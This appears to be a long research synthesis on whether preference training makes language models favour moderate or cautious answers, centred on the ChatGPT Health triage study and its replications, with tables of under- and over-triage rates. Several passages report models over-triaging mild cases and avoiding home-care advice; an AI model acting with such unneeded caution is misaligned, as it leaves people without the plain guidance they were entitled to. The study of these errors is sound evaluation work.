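Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, ran an early test of whether training on human preferences makes models more moderate or more cautious. They fine-tuned the model Mistral 7B on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour, then asked both versions whether they were risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The original model mostly chose risk-neutral, the middle option, while the fine-tuned model chose risk-averse 98% of the time. The fine-tuned model also invested less in a gamble, and telling it to prefer risk did not easily reverse the change.

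In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared developers' own pretrained and instruction-tuned models and found a much smaller shift. On a 13-item questionnaire about financial risk, where lower scores mean less appetite for risk, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 27.8 to 25.6 after tuning and Qwen2.5 7B fell from 26.9 to 22.7. All four scores counted as average. Tuning also made Llama's attitude to risk easier to change. When it was instructed to be cautious or aggressive, its scores ranged from 21 to 31 before tuning and from 15 to 42 afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues used narrower training data, which may explain why the preference they created was harder to reverse.

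A moderate average score can also come from inconsistent answers. Wang and colleagues fitted standard formulas for risk preference to the models' choices between lotteries. The best formula predicted 70% of Llama's choices before tuning and 94% afterwards. Some of the untuned model's apparent moderation may therefore have been noise.

Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested versions of Mistral 7B from successive stages of training, sampling ten answers per question from each version on 200 questions. All ten answers were similar on 0% of questions after pretraining, 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after preference training. The effect was small for this model.

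The most direct evidence comes from Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. The models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. This happened for both sides of all six value scales, even when the original model had leaned the other way. The models also became worse at taking the opposite side on request, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched it. Extra training on identifying the matching answer restored much of their ability to take the opposite side while largely preserving the new default.

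Dierking and colleagues caution that their one-sided training is not meant to represent deployed models, which usually combine many objectives. Ordinary fine-tuning may have less effect. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) swapped the instruction data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning can set a default when its examples consistently favour one answer, but otherwise leaves many existing tendencies in place.

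### Copying human attitudes to risk

Pretraining text describes many human decisions, so a model might also learn how people weigh risks by copying their choices. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B respond to descriptions of human choices. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a safe payment and a lottery that paid 10 units of either currency. When the safe payment was also 10 units, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it only if it was in the popular currency. This fell to 17.0% when the safe payment was 5 units, so the copying weakened but did not disappear when it became more costly.

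The second study removed the logical basis for copying by having people choose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were worth the same. The models still favoured Tenits to a similar degree. In its written answers, GPT-4o always treated these choices as evidence of a preference for Tenits.

The other studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. A score of 1 means equal weight, and 2 means losses count double. Qwen scored 1.74 after reading that people in an experiment were loss-averse, compared with about 0.93 after reading that people sought gains. The results were almost the same whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43. GPT-4o copied loss aversion even from an analysis that described it as a bias. Its score was 1.09 without any research to read and 1.79 after it read the analysis's abstract, which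 reported strong loss aversion.

These studies changed only the prompts and not the training, so they do not show where the models' usual attitudes to risk come from. In the test with scientific abstracts, the models may have copied the reported behaviour partly because the instructions told them to use only the information provided. Still, the results make it plausible that a model could learn from accounts of what patients usually do without learning whether they were right to do it. If most people in such accounts waited a day or two, the model might recommend waiting.

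A model's choices between gambles may be a poor guide to the advice it gives. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 on risk surveys, choices between lotteries, and personal dilemmas written by people, such as whether to start a new career. Survey answers predicted how risky a model's advice was, but lottery choices did not, and the researchers found a similar pattern in people. Because a triage recommendation is a form of advice, this weakens the case for drawing conclusions about triage from the lottery and investment results. The risk surveys may be more relevant, although the study did not test medical triage.

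### From fallback answers to triage errors

These experiments show that training can make a model's fallback answer moderate, cautious or extreme, but not that fallback answers explain a deployed model's triage errors. Some triage results do look like a fallback. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models on cases that unfolded in stages, using the same five-level scale as the Californian nurses. Every model's answers clustered at levels 2 and 3, and every model under-triaged level 1 patients, the most urgent, by rating them closer to the middle of the scale.

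However, the clustering appeared at every stage. A fallback should lose influence as the model receives more useful information, so the clustering could equally reflect a constant preference for levels 2 and 3. Level 1 patients can also be misclassified in only one direction. To show that training caused the pattern, researchers would need to change the labels on the unfamiliar triage examples and check whether the errors changed to match.

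The fallback account is also narrower than it may seem. Kang and colleagues note that it describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. The traveller with the swollen calf is a standard medical example, so a model's training data probably includes many similar descriptions. The uncertainty about that patient comes from missing facts, such as a scan result, rather than from an unfamiliar kind of case. If the model chooses C, the cause could be a wrong decision threshold rather than a fallback.

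Researchers could help separate these explanations by describing the same patient in unusual language without changing the medical facts. A well-calibrated doctor's probabilities would stay the same, but the case would be less familiar to the model. If the model's answers moved towards the middle, that would support the fallback account, while unchanged answers would make the decision threshold a more likely cause.

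## The ChatGPT Health triage test

The most direct claim that an AI system in public use tends to choose the middle action comes from the same study as the case of the traveller with the swollen calf. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it through its ordinary web interface from 9 to 11 January. Their best-known result is that it under-triaged clear emergencies in 51.6% of its responses. That figure comes from 64 responses about two invented patients, one of whom accounts for most of the errors.

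### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version contained only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as vital signs, examination results and laboratory values. They gave ChatGPT Health each of these 60 cases in 16 variants, covering every combination of four factors: whether the patient was Black or white, was a man or a woman, repeated a misleading remark about the illness ("My friend said it's nothing serious"), and mentioned an obstacle to care, such as limited insurance. This produced 960 responses.

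Each response came from a new conversation. The prompt asked for a short explanation, a triage level from A to D, and a confidence from 0 to 100%. It told the service to use only the information in the message. The choice was forced, because the service had to pick a level even if it would normally ask questions first.

One physician on the team collected clinical guidelines for each scenario. That physician and two others then independently assigned the reference levels. Their agreement was 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They accepted only one level in the 30 clear cases and two neighbouring levels in the other 30, which were edge cases.

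Most edge cases were on the border between C and D, and the traveller's case shows why. According to *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, the team's notes on its answer key, British guidelines require a scan within 24 hours when a clot is likely. If a local clinic can do the scan in that time, C is safe. Otherwise the patient should go to the emergency department. The right level therefore depends partly on local services, which ChatGPT Health had no information about.

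### Accuracy by level

In the clear cases, accuracy was high in the middle of the scale and low at both ends.

| Correct level | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

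Every response that under-triaged an emergency recommended C, and most that over-triaged a home-care case recommended B. No response sent a home-care patient to the emergency department. Careless guessing probably doesn't explain this pattern, because guesses would also often have been wrong when the correct answer was B or C.

However, the errors at B and C do not look like central tendency bias. Of the 46 errors, 43 went outward, from B down to A or from C up to D. Central tendency bias should have produced few errors at these levels, mostly from B to C or from C to B.

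The service avoided the bottom of the scale (A) but not the top (D). Ramaswamy and colleagues' counts imply that it recommended D in at least 66 responses to clear cases, although only 64 called for it. It recommended A in at most 55, although 128 called for it.

Of the 35 responses that sent C patients to the emergency department, 22 were for one patient with sudden weakness on one side of the face. The reference diagnosis was Bell's palsy, a condition of the facial nerve. This weakness can also be a sign of stroke, which may be why the service recommended emergency care.

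Over-triage of mild cases was more widespread. It affected all four home-care patients, ranging from 13 of 32 responses for a sore throat to 31 of 32 for a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding. Advising that person to see a doctor in the next few weeks has fairly minor downsides, and some doctors might prefer it. In the accuracy figures, it counts as one error, the same as sending an emergency patient home to wait.

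### The emergency cases

The clear emergencies were an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). This exchange is in the published *Peer Review File*. The table shows how many responses under-triaged each patient.

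| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. This 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times, with only brief relief. The service's explanations described the patient's mildly raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then discounted it on the grounds that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the service identified the warning sign and then rationalised it away.

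The carbon dioxide reading is a poor example of a warning sign, though. In its notes, *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, the team describes the value as normal for blood taken from a vein, with no independent bearing on the patient's outlook. The team bases the emergency label on the failure of the inhaler. The service therefore still gave the wrong triage level, but the quotations are weaker evidence of why.

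The four-level scale may also have contributed, because none of its levels matches the advice in the American asthma plan cited in the notes. The plan tells patients whose inhaler has not helped to call their doctor immediately, and to go to hospital if they are still in difficulty after 15 minutes and have not reached the doctor. A model that favoured "call a doctor now" had to choose between the emergency department and C, a wait of a day or more, which is much too slow by the plan's standard.

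For the patient with ketoacidosis, the service chose the emergency department in 27 of 32 responses, and all five failures came when it had the test results. Those results were borderline. The ketone level, for example, was 2.8, just under the diagnostic threshold of 3.0. According to the notes, borderline results strengthen the case for emergency care, because ketoacidosis usually develops within 24 hours and the patient is likely to cross the threshold soon. The service may have given too much weight to the more normal values. In one response that under-triaged the patient, it called potassium and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, "currently okay, which is reassuring".

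The service recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to the textbook emergencies. Adding these responses to the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate from 51.6% to 17.2%. Neither figure estimates how often the service would miss a real emergency, because the researchers chose which patients to include. Of the six emergency patients, the service usually under-triaged one, occasionally under-triaged another and never under-triaged the other four. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the original test and the textbook test on 27 January.

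After seeing these results, the reviewer concluded that the model handled emergencies better than the paper had first suggested. The reviewer also objected that the 960 responses were not separate tests, because the variations in each case had little effect on the answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed and added a warning that the failures were concentrated in emergencies that develop over time, and that they had not tested whether the same problem affects other conditions.

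### Cases with and without test results

The paired versions of each case provide a rough test of how the service responds when it has less information. If it has a central tendency bias, missing results should move its answers from both extremes toward the middle.

| Correct level | Correct with results | Correct without results | Main change without results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 65.6% | 4.7% | more answers too high |
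| B: weeks | 96.9% | 89.1% | more answers too low |
| C: 24 to 48 hours | 86.2% | 67.5% | more answers too high |
| D: emergency department | 43.8% | 53.1% | fewer answers too low |

The service over-triaged home-care cases in 95.3% of responses without results and 34.4% with them, which fits the prediction. But missing results also moved C patients away from the middle. The service sent them to the emergency department in 31.2% of responses without results and 12.5% with them. Together, these changes look more like caution under uncertainty than a pull to the centre.

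The emergency cases provide little additional evidence. The service under-triaged the case in 15 of 32 responses without results and 18 of 32 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without results, it did better on ketoacidosis but slightly worse on asthma, which the combined figures don't show.

Test results change what the evidence shows as well as how much of it there is, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. When the patient with the sore throat had a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, the service recommended staying at home every time. Without the test, it recommended a doctor in 13 of 16 responses. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of needing a doctor is 0.20 before the test and 0.05 after it. If missing a needed visit is five times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the patient should see a doctor when that chance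 is above 0.17. Seeing a doctor is then the right action before the test, and staying at home is right after it. The answer key accepts only staying at home in both cases, so a sound response to uncertainty would count as over-triage.

Some edge cases have a similar problem. For a patient with kidney disease and leg cramps, the team wrote in its notes that D is defensible only when blood results show high potassium and worsening kidney function. But its answer key lists C or D as correct in both versions of the case.

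Test results had a more striking effect on a separate safeguard, a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although blood tests don't measure suicide risk. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested five more suicidal patients, the banner appeared unpredictably, and for one patient it appeared more often with test results. The difference seen with the first patient was real but did not extend to the others. The asthma result also rests mainly on one patient, and the textbook emergencies don't show whether similar cases would produce the same result.

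### Misleading remarks and stated confidence

The remarks from friends had a clear effect only in edge cases. The service's recommendation differed from its baseline answer to the same case in 8 of 240 responses without a remark (3.3%) and 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). After adjusting for differences between cases, a remark multiplied the odds of a change by 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Of the 32 changed recommendations, 30 stayed within the levels that the physicians accepted.

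According to the abstract, this was an effect of friends or family minimising symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care. However, some of the remarks were falsely alarming. Of the 40 changes, including those without a remark, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care, which does not suggest a tendency in either direction.

A decision threshold could produce this pattern without any central tendency bias. A small influence can change the answer when a case is close to the threshold, but should rarely change it when the case is far away. Consistent with this, the remarks had no significant effect on under-triage in clear cases at levels C and D, where the rate was 13.4% with a remark and 17.9% without. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect either, although the study was too small to rule out meaningful differences.

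The edge cases also give mixed evidence on caution. When the physicians accepted either C or D, the service chose C 72.7% of the time. This could reflect a preference for the middle or a low cost ratio at the top of the scale. But when the physicians accepted either B or C, the service chose D in 15 of 64 responses, which neither explanation predicts.

A reviewer asked whether the service's stated confidence was lower when it made mistakes. Its confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. In the *Peer Review File*, Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that this gap arose because some cases were harder than others. Among answers to the same case, a 10-point increase in confidence was associated with 0.78 times the odds of a correct answer (confidence interval 0.39 to 1.54). They conclude that the service's confidence does not indicate whether its triage is accurate.

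This was a weak test because the service often gave the same answer to every variant of a case, which left few differences for confidence to predict. The confidence figure also can't separate a bad forecast from a bad decision, because it isn't the model's probability that the patient has an emergency. A model that answers C with 80% confidence could put that probability at 2% or 18%. If missing an emergency is five times as bad as a false alarm, the right action at 2% differs from the right action at 18%.

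### Scarce extremes as an explanation

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the central tendency bias they describe may arise because extreme cases are scarce in training data. A reviewer proposed this explanation, and they adopted it when they revised the paper. Neither they nor the reviewer examined any training data, and the study did not compare models trained on different mixes of cases.

The perfect score on textbook emergencies is consistent with this explanation. In the earlier example of scarce emergencies, the estimate for a doubtful patient fell from 0.50 to 0.14, below the threshold at 5 to 1. The same scarcity would lower the estimate for a patient with an obvious stroke only from 0.99 to 0.94. Scarcity could therefore cause a model to miss less obvious emergencies while still recognising obvious ones.

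The other results fit this explanation less well. The same scarcity should make the service less likely to send C patients to the emergency department, yet it did so in more than a fifth of responses. Scarcity could explain the errors at the bottom of the scale only if home-care cases were also scarce compared with cases that need a doctor within weeks. This is possible, since people with minor complaints may leave fewer medical records, but the study gives no evidence for it.

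A simpler possible explanation for the home-care errors is that the service avoids telling people to stay at home unless it has good evidence that this is safe. The emergency errors would then need a separate explanation, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the service recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. This fits the six emergency patients better than a general tendency to choose the middle levels. Reliance on familiar patterns could also explain why the service so often recommended the emergency department for facial weakness. However, the evidence for failures in developing emergencies comes from only two patients. A stronger test would include many such emergencies, each described at several stages, with reference levels set by doctors outside the research team.

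The study also describes an early version of the service. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that a newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, under-triaged high-risk respiratory cases in 4 of 50 responses. Those cases were different from the ones in the original test, so this is not a repeat of it.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Ramaswamy and colleagues did not try other wordings of the prompt, but they argue that the service would be unlikely to do better with real patients, who often give incomplete information. That argument is weaker if the service can ask for the missing facts, which the prompt prevented. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) attributes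 the failures to this exam-style format, while Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the result to the service's implied cost ratio.

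## Repeating the triage test with other models and answer formats

When ChatGPT Health chose C for an emergency, the cause could have been the model, the exam-style prompt or the four-level scale. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tried to separate these possible causes in two studies of other models. In an earlier version of the paper, which contained only the first study, they attributed the failures to the exam-style format. After the second study pointed the other way, they withdrew the general claim that models triage better when allowed to answer naturally.

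### One asthma patient, two kinds of answer

For the first study, language models wrote 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. One was an asthma attack that needed emergency care. Five models each answered it 25 times by choosing one of four letters and 25 times in free text, with the same patient description in both formats. The table shows how often they recommended the emergency department.

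| Model | Forced choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models could evidently identify this emergency, but they usually chose a less urgent level when they had to answer with a letter. The original prompt's other restrictions, such as the ban on asking questions, had no comparable effect.

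The result depends heavily on how the patient is described, though. In a smaller forced-choice test, the same three models each chose the emergency level in 0 of 5 runs when given a structured description and in 5 of 5 when given a short message in a patient's voice. The background instructions also differed between the two versions, so the wording may not be the only cause.

The two models' results reversed for the original study's asthma patient. With the exact original prompt and no test results, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in all 16 variants of the case, while Claude Opus did so in only 7. Misleading remarks from friends also changed Claude Opus's answers. For the patient with ketoacidosis and no test results, it recommended the emergency department in all 8 variants without a remark, but in only 1 of the 8 with one. ChatGPT Health had recommended the emergency department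 for that patient every time. A forced choice can therefore produce a middle answer, but which model gives it varies from case to case.

Across all 17 scenarios, the models were right 70.1% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in free text and 63.6% of the time under the exam-style restrictions.

### The original cases in four formats

The second study used the 60 original cases, without the added remarks or obstacles to care. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered them in four formats. An answer counted as right if it fell within the levels that the original physicians accepted.

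| Wording of the case | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's voice | 84.4% | 78.7% |

The 81.8% figure is for the exact original prompt, and the 80.6% figure is for the same prompt without its answer instructions. For the other two formats, a language model rewrote each case as a patient's message that was meant to keep the same facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency.

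Removing the answer instructions alone made little difference to accuracy, which was highest when the models had to answer patient wording with a letter. Accuracy fell only when the models answered patient wording in free text, and most of that fall came from Claude Opus, GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude Sonnet. The differences are small and may be less certain than the reported significance tests indicate, because those tests did not account for the models answering the same cases.

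The reversal has several likely causes. In the first study, the patient-style condition also removed the background instructions, and its shortest messages left out measurements, while the second study held the facts fixed. Some patients were also much less obviously ill. The original patient had thirst, mild nausea and mild stomach discomfort, whereas the patient with ketoacidosis in the first study had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast.

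Fraile Navarro and colleagues emphasize most how free-text answers are scored. A program can read a letter directly, but two language models had to judge which level each free-text answer recommended. This may explain why free-text answers scored lower than letter answers in the second study. It cannot explain the reversal by itself, because language models also judged the free-text answers in the first study.

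The exact-prompt result also allows a rough comparison with ChatGPT Health, which scored 80.0% on the same versions of the 60 cases. On the four emergency cases, the six models under-triaged in 8 of 48 responses (16.7%), and ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of four. The one-in-four figure makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was, because its answer for the asthma patient without test results was correct in this version of the case but wrong in the other 15.

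ChatGPT Health and the six models differed most clearly on the asthma patient with test results. ChatGPT Health usually under-triaged this patient, while the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. One reason may be ChatGPT Health's underlying model. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists it as a version of GPT-5 mini, which is smaller and older than GPT-5.4, one of the six.

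### How a missing "today" creates a middle answer

Results for the emergency cases changed a lot, which the overall accuracies don't show. The table shows how many answers the two judges counted as "go to the emergency department now". Where they disagreed, it gives both counts.

| Emergency case | Exact prompt | Original wording, free text | Patient wording, letter | Patient wording, free text |
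|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 |
| Asthma, with results | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 16.7% | 35.4% | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The 50% is close to the original 51.6% but has a different meaning, because every free-text answer that counted as under-triage advised care the same day. The models typically told the asthma patient without test results to be seen within hours, at an urgent-care clinic or an emergency department. They told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check their glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The judges had instructions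 to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions, so they chose C, "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours".

The scale has no level for "today". C means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D means going to the emergency department now. If a model tells a patient to go to a clinic within 8 hours, the timing is closer to D but the place is closer to C. The judges had to choose one of the two levels. By choosing C, they recorded a wait of at least a day that the model had not recommended.

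A model that chooses the letter itself also has to round. If the right answer lies halfway between C and D, and under-triage is penalized five times as heavily as over-triage, the penalty is 2.5 for C and 0.5 for D, so the model should choose D. With patient wording and a forced letter, the six models chose D in every run for two of the three cases in which free-text answers had counted as under-triage.

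ChatGPT Health may have rounded the other way. In one response about the asthma patient, it wrote that the attack "is unstable and needs prompt treatment" and then chose C. If "prompt" meant that day, it chose the more dangerous of the two closest options. A simple test would be to add a fifth level, "see a doctor today". If the answers to the emergency cases moved from C to that level, the original errors would be less serious than they appear.

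Most free-text answers were also provisional. By a keyword count, 60% recommended more urgent care only if certain facts, which the model did not have, were true, and 37% asked the patient a question. A real patient could reply, but the test treated the first answer as final. A physician on the team reviewed a deliberately difficult sample of 23 answers and rated 20 as safe. The sample included two answers to the emergency cases, and the physician considered C appropriate for both.

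Each format produced new responses, so the models may also have given less urgent advice in free text than in their letter answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring.

### The case for forced choice

Before these replications appeared, a peer reviewer of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* suggested letting the service answer freely and then assigning its answers to triage levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a forced choice links answers reproducibly to levels fixed in advance and leaves less room for subjective interpretation. They conceded that forcing a choice might change how much a model hedges.

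The second study supports part of this defence. The two judges disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers to patient-worded cases and agreed on only 13 of 24 in the physician's difficult sample, so free text is not a neutral standard either. But a reproducible format can still give a misleading result, as the first study's asthma patient shows.

The second study also bears on their argument that real patients would probably get no better advice, because patients' messages are less complete and organised. Its results support that argument more for missing facts than for informal language. Informal wording alone did no harm when the models had to answer with a letter, but missing information did seem to matter. With the exact prompt, accuracy was 86.7% for cases with test results and 76.9% for cases without them.

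Other instructions can matter as much as the answer format. In an exploratory test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to distinguish how serious a condition was from how soon it needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% on the patient-worded cases, up from 74.2% in ordinary free text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. But the new instructions also replaced the four timed levels with options such as "urgent care", and each model answered each case only once, so the cause of these changes is unclear.

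### Clinical information inside smaller models

A model might choose the wrong level because it misjudges the case, or because it fails to turn a sound judgment into the right answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used the same 60 cases to distinguish these causes by examining the internals of three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. On patient-worded cases, requiring the model to answer with a letter lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 71.7% to 55.0%, but raised that of Gemma 3 12B from 71.7% to 81.7%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also rose, from 68.3% to 75.0%, though that difference could be due to chance.

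The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. In each model, they selected three features that respond to medical text. In both formats, these features were almost always most active while the model was reading the case. Just before the model chose a letter, they were inactive in all 60 cases, in every model. The features active at that point responded mostly to the answer instructions and the list of options.

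A feature that responds to medical text may not indicate how urgent the case is, so the researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict from the models' internal activity whether the emergency department was an accepted answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.95 and 1.00 in both formats while the models were reading the case. Just before the models had to answer with a letter, the scores were 0.87 for Gemma 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 12B and 0.53 for Qwen.

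These results suggest that the models pick up information about urgency, and that the format mainly affects how they select an answer. But the classifiers did not test whether a model can tell a clear emergency from a patient who could safely wait a day, which is the distinction that matters most for under-triage. They separated milder cases from the 28 in which the answer key accepted the emergency department, and in 24 of those 28 the key also accepted C.

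The amount of information that remained at the answer point also did not match the models' accuracy. Gemma 4B kept the most but had the lowest forced-choice accuracy, while Qwen's score at that point was near chance and it still got 75.0% right. When the researchers altered the internal features most closely linked to the format in Gemma 4B, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed. Answer selection is a plausible explanation for the errors, but the study does not show that it caused them.

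A further experiment tested whether the models favoured certain letters, such as C. The researchers reassigned the letters to the four recommendations in all 23 other orders. The models kept the same letter 21% to 23% of the time, which is no more than chance, but kept the same recommendation 64% to 83% of the time, so their preferences were mostly for recommendations rather than letters. Across these orders, Gemma 4B recommended the emergency department in only 2 of 1,380 answers, although the answer key listed it as acceptable in nearly half the cases.

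### Errors at each level of urgency

Average accuracy cannot show a pull to the centre because it combines errors in both directions, so the next table gives the accuracy at each level for cases with one correct answer. It includes results from *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), which used 112 psychiatric cases and a nearly identical scale. The main difference is that B meant an assessment within a week.

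| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, forced choice | 35% | 93% | 77% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B, forced choice | 12% | 88% | 10% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, free text | 0% | 75% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, forced choice | 25% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B, free text | 25% | 88% | 70% | 25% |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases | 46% | 20% | 52% | 94% |

Gemma 4B's free-text answers come closest to the pattern expected from central tendency bias. They were usually right at the two middle levels and never right at either end. Gemma 12B's answers show a weaker version of this pattern in both formats. The percentages for the end levels are based on only eight cases at A and four at D, and some of the free-text errors at D may again be due to the lack of a "today" level.

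Gemma 4B also tended toward a different middle level in each format. It got 14 cases right in free text but wrong when it had to answer with a letter, and in 13 of those its answer changed from C to B. This looks more like a tendency to give particular recommendations than a consistent tendency toward the midpoint of the scale.

For the six larger models in the replication, the available counts do not separate all four levels. In free text with patient wording, the judges recorded 137 under-triage and 170 over-triage labels, counting each judge separately. Cases with test results had 34 under-triage and 76 over-triage labels, while cases without them had 103 and 94. Having less information therefore mainly increased under-triage, although the under-triage total includes the same-day answers that the judges scored as C.

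In the psychiatric results, by contrast, 763 of the 786 errors were too urgent, as expected if the chatbots were generally cautious. They over-triaged 54% of cases at A, 80% at B and 48% at C, and under-triaged in only 23 of 415 responses to emergencies. All 23 of those responses were C, so looking only at missed emergencies would have wrongly suggested a pull to the middle.

In a second test, Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the four levels from the prompt and asked for a one-sentence recommendation. The chatbots still over-triaged far more often than they under-triaged (39.6% against 1.4%) and recognised 96.2% of emergencies, so the answer format does not explain their caution. The main test forced the chatbots to choose from a scale with no "today" level, so forcing a choice and omitting that level do not always lead to widespread under-triage.

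However, the psychiatric test was less suited to detecting central tendency bias, which should be strongest when the evidence is poor. GPT-5.4 wrote each case to fit a particular level, and the messages contained all the facts needed to choose it. Clinicians also agreed less often about cases written for B and C, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. But accuracy was still lowest at B among the cases on which the clinicians largely agreed.

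Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a result for OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians, on the original medical cases. When emergency cases lacked test results, 25% of its responses under-triaged them, and none did when the results were included. The six models in the replication also missed emergencies under the exact prompt only when test results were absent. But ChatGPT Health did slightly worse on emergencies when it had the results. The idea that reassuring test values lead models to play down emergencies may therefore apply only to ChatGPT Health.

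The psychiatric study gives some evidence that the problem lies in decision thresholds. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency similarly and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The researchers fitted a rule for each chatbot to correct its chosen levels, then applied it to reworded messages. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots recognised just as many emergencies. Since the reworded messages described the same patients, this does not show that the corrections would work for new patients.

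## Model ratings compared with expert labels

Hospital records let researchers compare models with clinicians on thousands of patients. Unlike the written cases in triage tests, where researchers choose the mix of patients, the records cover the people who actually arrived. They include the notes staff made at the time and the urgency level a nurse or doctor assigned. Models in these comparisons often rate patients as more urgent than the clinicians did. This can look like caution even when a model is favoring the middle levels, because its average rating will rise if it overrates the less urgent patients by more than it underrates the most urgent ones.

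### Emergency department records

The largest comparison, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models on 39,375 records from a university hospital in Thessaloniki. Physicians there had rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, the five-level scale that the Californian nurses used, on which level 1 is the most urgent. The models received each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs.

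The average shift in the table is how many levels more urgent the model's ratings were than the physicians', on average. Weighted kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, and large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

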